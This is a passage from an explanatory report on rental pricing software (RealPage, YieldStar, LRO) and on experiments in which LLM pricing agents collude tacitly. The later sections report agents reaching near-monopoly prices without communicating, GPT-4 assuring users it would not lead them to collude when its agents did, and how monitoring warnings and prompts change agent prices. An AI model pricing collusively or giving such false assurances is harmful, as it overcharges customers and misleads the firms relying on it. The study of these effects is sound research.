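During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used pricing software charged less than comparable non-users and filled more apartments. This is good evidence of responsive pricing, and it supports RealPage's claim that its software recommends rent cuts as well as increases. In the recovery, users charged more and had more vacancies, which either responsive pricing or collusion could explain.

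The comparison between neighbourhoods points towards coordination. Where more buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Responsive pricing alone should not produce that combination. The number of nearby buildings using the other product made no significant difference. But users in areas where the same product was common might also have had higher costs, so Calder-Wang and Kim then ran a more formal test.

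The researchers first estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. If a typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%, because renters have fewer places to go. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each building's markup over cost under two assumptions, that it priced independently and that users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the building's costs.

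The test then uses features that should affect a building's markup but not its costs, such as how many similar buildings compete with it. If the assumed pricing model is right, unexplained differences in estimated cost should be uncorrelated with these features. For 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximisation fit the data better than independent pricing among YieldStar users (test statistic 2.93) and among LRO users (2.67). Values above 1.96 are significant. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For the merged company's customers in 2018 and 2019, when RealPage was still running the products separately, the statistic for full coordination was 1.48, too low to choose between the two models.

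The result for LRO fits poorly with the theory that pooled private data caused the higher rents. LRO relied much less on such data than YieldStar did, yet its users' rents also fitted joint profit maximisation better. Perhaps a common pricing rule is enough to coordinate rents, as the American Antitrust Institute feared. But LRO customers sometimes entered rivals' confidential figures, so the comparison is imperfect. Both products may also have made the same kind of error. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that software that underestimates how readily tenants leave, or ignores competitors, can recommend supracompetitive rents without anyone intending it to. They could not examine the software and do not claim to know which explanation is right.

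### Landlords without the software

The conclusion used to depend on how well other landlords priced their apartments. In an earlier version of *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2023) found that their evidence fitted either coordination or widespread pricing errors before adoption. Many property managers tried above all to keep their buildings full, which can mean charging less than the market would bear. If software ends that habit, rents rise even without coordination. According to *Investigation of Alleged 'Algorithmic Collusion' In Rental Housing* (Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues, 2025), that earlier work favoured coordination only if landlords without the software priced efficiently, which Calder-Wang and Kim did not assume.

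The 2026 version avoids the problem by testing users separately. The software gives no advice to non-users, so the equations for users' markups require no assumption about how well non-users set their rents. This makes the finding of joint profit maximisation considerably stronger than in 2023.

Non-users still matter for measuring how much the software changed rents. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups were 49% too high in 2009 to 2011 and 29% too low in 2016 to 2019. A landlord who adopted the software late in the period would therefore probably have raised rents even if the software had recommended independent prices. In Seattle in 2009, responsive pricing lowered users' rents by more than coordination raised them, but by 2019 both were pushing rents up.

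Coordination alone added an estimated $24.90 a month per apartment in 2019. The figure would be $53.10 if RealPage coordinated all its customers after the merger. Calder-Wang used $53.10 as the headline number in slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026, but the test for the merged company did not establish full coordination, so $25 is the better supported estimate. That comes to about $105 million a month across 4.2 million apartments, or $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives the annual total as $1.5 billion. These amounts are differences between two calculated markups, not observed changes in rent when coordination stopped.

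### Other explanations and the 2017 merger

Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol offer a more favourable account of the software, summarised on the economics blog Managerial Econ (2026). In their model, a nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a competitor that raises its rent, so the two buildings already compete weakly and gain little by coordinating. An article on PYMNTS uses this to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is so small. The model also implies that landlords compete harder when they share information about occupancy. This is difficult to reconcile with the higher rents and extra vacancies in neighbourhoods where many buildings used the same product.

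Shared information might also change rents without collusion. A preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, tries to separate the two effects.

RealPage's purchase of LRO is a possible test of coordination because it gave many competing landlords the same vendor without changing who owned the buildings. Majidzadeh and colleagues found no consistent effect on rents in cities where the combined company had a large share, and Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect. These results are weak evidence against coordination, since RealPage kept the two products and their databases separate. Majidzadeh and colleagues also found that likely RealPage clients charged $0.23 more per square foot than similar buildings, or $184 a month for an 800-square-foot apartment. This is so far above the $25 estimate that most of it probably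 reflects differences in quality that their matching missed.

### The White House estimate and RealPage's reply

The most publicized figure came from President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* estimated that coordination cost tenants in buildings with RealPage's software an average of $70 a month in 2023, or 4% of their rent, and $3.8 billion in total.

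The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) bases the calculation on two figures from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. A building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses 4.79% of its tenants, but if all buildings do so, together they lose only 1.93%. For a group of buildings that use the same software, the Council chose a number between the two based on the group's share of the market.

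Suppose one product sets the rents for a fifth of a city's apartments, at an average of $1,800. The group's elasticity of demand is 4.79 − 0.2 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.22. The profit-maximising markup is the rent divided by this elasticity, or $427, which implies that supplying an apartment costs $1,373. A single building with the same cost and an elasticity of 4.79 would charge $1,736. The Council would count the $64 difference as the monthly cost of coordination.

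The calculation assumes that landlords are coordinating, so it gives a positive cost wherever landlords use the software, even in a city where they all set rents independently. The Council stated this assumption and cited Calder-Wang and Kim's research to support it. The calculation also assumes that landlords would compete without the software. The result is also sensitive to the estimates of demand. With the figures in Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 version, 3.26 and 1.30, the cost in the example rises from $64 to $109. Both studies probably understate the total in one respect, because they leave out other landlords who raise their rents in response.

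RealPage's spokeswoman, Jennifer Bowcock, called the report "riddled with flawed assumptions" and complained that the Council had never contacted the company, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). In a longer version of the statement, reported by WSB-TV in Atlanta, Bowcock said the Council did not have RealPage's data and had wrongly assumed that all property managers set coordinated rents. She added that the software tailors its recommendations to each property's strategy.

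The complaint about data is weak because the Council relied on usage rates that RealPage had published and on Zillow's rent index. The complaint about the assumption is fair, but tailored recommendations do not rule out coordination, since an owner of many buildings would also charge a different rent in each. Coordination depends on whether the software calculates how many tenants one building would lose by raising its rent alone, or how many all its users would lose by raising rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim could not tell from the public descriptions which it does.

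### Which findings are about RealPage

Calder-Wang and Kim's study examines rents set with RealPage's YieldStar and LRO products. It does not cover AIRM, which RealPage introduced in 2020, after the data end. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a positive result from a test like theirs could justify an investigation or count as a plus factor in court. Such a result cannot show that landlords agreed to anything, and they describe it as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". The Council's estimate also concerns RealPage, but it helps only in judging the size of the harm once someone has shown coordination by other means.

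The German study applies to RealPage only by analogy. Petrol is a different product, and stations can see each other's prices and change their own several times a day. The analogy is closer if competing stations shared a vendor, but nobody has established whether they did. The nearest evidence from American apartments on separate programs that learn independently is the comparison between YieldStar and LRO users before the merger. That test found no significant sign of coordination.

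## Language models as pricing agents, and the laws that would apply to them

Calvano's Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on high prices, so a real firm was unlikely to use them. A large language model (LLM) has already learned from a vast body of text, and a firm can use it by describing the task in ordinary English. An LLM pricing agent receives market data and written instructions, called a prompt, and sets the firm's price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed pairs of these agents in Calvano's simulated market. They note in their August 2026 revision that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

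### What an agent sees and writes

The competitive price in this market is again about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. With sales scaled up by 100, each firm earns about 22.3 a period at the first and 33.75 at the second. Each run lasts 300 periods, and in every period each agent receives:

- its instructions, its cost per unit, and a price above which nobody would buy
- a record of up to 100 past periods, with both firms' prices but only its own sales and profit
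- two notes that it wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights

The agent then writes out its reasoning, updates both notes and chooses a price. It does not know the demand formula, cannot send messages, and is not told that its competitor is also a program. The notes are its only memory apart from the price record. When the researchers erased the notes in a test with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly price in 6 of 12 runs instead of all 12.

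Fish and colleagues print one example of such a record. In period 4 the agent charged 1.75 while its rival charged 2.50, and the agent earned 52.90. The rival then lowered its price step by step. By period 9 both charged 1.80 and the agent earned 32.66, almost the monopoly profit, although its plan still called for pricing a little below the rival.

### How the prompt changed the price

The main experiment used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the monopoly price when it had no competitor. Two prompts, P1 and P2, both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. P1 also told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". P2 invited risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

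The researchers ran each prompt 21 times and measured the last 50 periods. With P2, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With P1, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When the researchers asked P1 agents whether undercutting sells more, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials, so they already had the information in P2.

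In February 2026, the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, but profits averaged only 27.2, a profit gain (Δ) of about 0.43. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would each earn 32.5, so prices must have varied considerably between firms, periods or runs. GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but it captured less of the monopoly profit than GPT-4 did with either prompt.

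In another test, P2 also stated that earlier profit is always preferable. Impatience should weaken collusion, as it did with Q-learning, but the average price hardly changed and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. A firm or regulator cannot safely guess what a change in the prompt's wording will do.

When a P1 agent met a P2 agent, both charged more than the competitive price, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more than its rival. This suggests that a firm might gain by choosing P2, the less collusive prompt, but that depends on how the firm's own profit would change if it switched, and the test only compares its profit with its rival's. Two P1 agents earn close to monopoly profit, so a firm in that position would gain by switching to P2 only if it then earned even more.

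### Expected price wars and actual retaliation

The researchers searched the agents' plans to find out why the agents kept prices high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were about avoiding one, and 60% of the 221 came from P1 agents.

The researchers then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They returned each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it choose again. The agent's price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, so the content of the plans must have affected the price.

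The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. On average, a P1 agent followed a 10-cent cut by its rival with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period, and a P2 agent barely reacted. Suppose both firms charge 1.92 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.72. If the other responds as the P1 estimates predict, its price settles at about 1.88, and the firm that undercut earns about 39 a period instead of 34. Retaliation this mild would not deter undercutting, though agents may respond more harshly to large cuts than the average suggests.

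*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) found a similar pattern in markets with four sellers. After the first 30 periods, agents running low-cost Gemini and Claude models lowered their own prices in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts, yet prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues' results clearly count as autonomous algorithmic collusion, but they are less convincing as evidence of the reward-and-punishment scheme that Calvano's team found.

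### Unequal agents and more sellers

Competing firms will rarely use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied one feature of the agents at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using a version of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. The prompt set a discount factor of 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

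| Pairing | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% |

Two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price. Differences between agents in patience, data or type of program reduced prices, while a difference in model size had little effect.

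Keppo and colleagues also report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. All three percentages are measured against the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers enter. The next table shows the percentages recalculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Above that price |
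|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The runs with five sellers never settled, so the price for five sellers is the average of the lowest price in each run's final period. On this measure, four agents raised prices as much as two did, and five still charged noticeably more than the competitive price. The 3% figure therefore overstates the experiment's evidence that a few extra competitors solve the problem.

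Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithms. Lee's results make that look less promising when the alternatives are all language models. Lee put low-cost models from four companies into a four-seller market, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Sellers that all used Claude reached a profit gain of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT drifted above the monopoly price and earned less than competitive profits.

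Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92. Only the market with one seller per model was clearly lower, at 0.02, but that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Does the data experiment support the case against RealPage?

Keppo and colleagues call their 7% result "direct evidence" for the theory behind the government's case, that shared data helps competitors coordinate. Their experiment is only loosely comparable to the case, because one agent loses sight of its rival's ordinary prices while the other still sees everything. Under the RealPage settlement, every landlord can still see advertised rents, and the limits on rivals' confidential figures apply to all users. The researchers did not test a market in which both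 agents lose the same information.

The imbalance itself seems to have lowered prices. In a typical run, the agent without data stayed at 1.60, and its rival found it could charge 1.55 without provoking a response. If neither agent could see the other's prices, neither could exploit the other this way.

The result also depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, matched agents charged an average of 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price, and the data gap lowered the average only to 2.09, or 42% above. Both averages are above the monopoly price. If both firms charged the average, each would earn about 24 at 2.31 and 32 at 2.09, so the data gap may have made these agents more profitable.

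The paper's mathematical model is more relevant to RealPage than its experiment. A firm will keep to a high price if its discount factor is at least

G / (G + ρL)

- G is the extra profit from undercutting for one period.
- L is the profit lost in each later period if both firms return to the competitive price for good.
- ρ is the chance that the rival detects the cut.

Suppose that landlords A and B from the earlier example can charge only $1,800 or $1,200. If A cuts its rent, it gains $12,000 in the first month and loses $12,000 a month once B responds. To keep A from cutting, its discount factor must be at least 0.5 if B always notices the cut, but 0.8 if B notices only one cut in four. A tool that pools actual rents raises ρ, the probability that a cut is noticed, for every user, which is the government's theory expressed in the model's terms.

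The model also suggests a limit to that theory. Because the model assumes permanent retaliation, a landlord who values next month's income at 99% of this month's would keep the rent high even if B noticed only one cut in fifty. If retaliation lasts only a month or two, detection matters far more.

### Competitors who use the same model

In *Gibson*, competing hotels bought the same software without pooling their private data. The closest equivalent with language models is a market where competitors all rely on one company's model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. The language model in the paper has a tendency to recommend high prices, which changes as its maker retrains it, and a setting that controls how closely its answers follow that tendency. Cao and Hu show that prices must become competitive in the long run if the answers vary enough, but that high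 prices can persist above a critical level of consistency. Firms usually want consistent answers from software, so choosing a consistent model for ordinary business reasons could help to keep prices high.

In Lee's experiment, sellers running on the same model did not need to communicate to open at the same price. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers always opened at 2.50. Both prices are well above the four-seller monopoly price of 2.05. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets also settled at 3.00.

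Competitors might also share a prompt. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store, announced in January 2024, already offered customised chatbots for pricing. If rival shops choose the same chatbot, they give the same model the same instructions. This arrangement resembles a shared pricing tool, although each shop's data stays separate.

A firm could also use a language model once, to write a pricing rule that ordinary software then follows. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), most of the models given this task chose a form of tit-for-tat with a high starting price. An investigator who examined that firm's software would find a simple matching rule, but not the language model that wrote it.

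### What New York and California prohibit

Federal law requires an agreement for collusion to be illegal, so it would generally treat high prices reached by separate LLM agents like any other tacit collusion. Two states have adopted new rules on pricing algorithms.

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only rental housing. It concerns software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects data on rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses the data, and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law bars anyone from helping landlords agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing such software. It also bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on the software's recommendations. It makes no exception for public data, so it goes further than the RealPage settlement.

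How the law applies to separate agents is uncertain. Suppose landlord A runs its own language model on its own records and the rents that B and C advertise. A could argue that a program working for one landlord does not coordinate anything. A tenant could reply that the program collects several landlords' rents, analyses them and recommends a price. If courts accepted the tenant's reading, the law would cover much ordinary competitor research.

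California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing someone into adopting its recommendation. It also makes lawsuits easier to begin, because a complaint only has to make an agreement plausible, without ruling out independent action.

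AB 325 would not apply to two agents built on different systems, since they are not a common algorithm. A language model that two firms both use might meet the definition if each firm gives it competitors' prices. Even then, a plaintiff would have to prove an agreement or coercion, and neither occurred in Fish's experiment.

### Should the law cover separate agents?

The case for new rules is that customers can pay more even when every seller acts in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. A shopkeeper given the same answer could reasonably rely on it and still end up charging a collusive price. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that the debate has focused on data and neglected the effect of language.

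Keppo and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal antitrust enforcement at the department, told a conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance", meaning that companies must understand their pricing software. This view may affect how prosecutors judge a company's compliance programme, but they must still prove an agreement.

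Any new rule would also need a workable remedy. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and prompt P1. Without intervention, the average price was 1.73. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 1.58. A penalty that grew with overcharging lowered it to 1.51, although the agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula. Adding a third seller that charged random prices around 1.47 lowered the agents' average to 1.33, below the competitive level for that market. Garra ran each test only seven times.

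Keppo and colleagues got a much stronger response from GPT-5-mini by telling it to avoid collusion. Two patient agents then charged 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. A firm would soon delete an instruction that eliminated almost all its profit, and a regulator could not easily detect the deletion.

To apply the penalty, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from a known demand formula. Economists still disagree about that estimate for apartments after years of work. A rule against reacting to competitors' public prices would be easier to apply, but it could also stop firms from matching price cuts.

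It is also not obvious which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers did the most to raise prices, but they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced slightly below them. Punishing the firm that leads prices upward would miss the firms that gain the most.

There is also little evidence yet about real markets. The experiments use a few sellers, mostly with fixed costs and unchanging demand, and Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using LLM agents too recently for large-scale public data to exist. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to ban such agents now, but a weaker reason not to require firms to keep their prompts, model versions and agents' notes. Those records would let an investigator rerun an agent in a simulated market. The investigator would need to test it against its actual competitors' agents as well as copies of itself,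 because Lee's results show that the same model can behave very differently depending on which agents it competes with.
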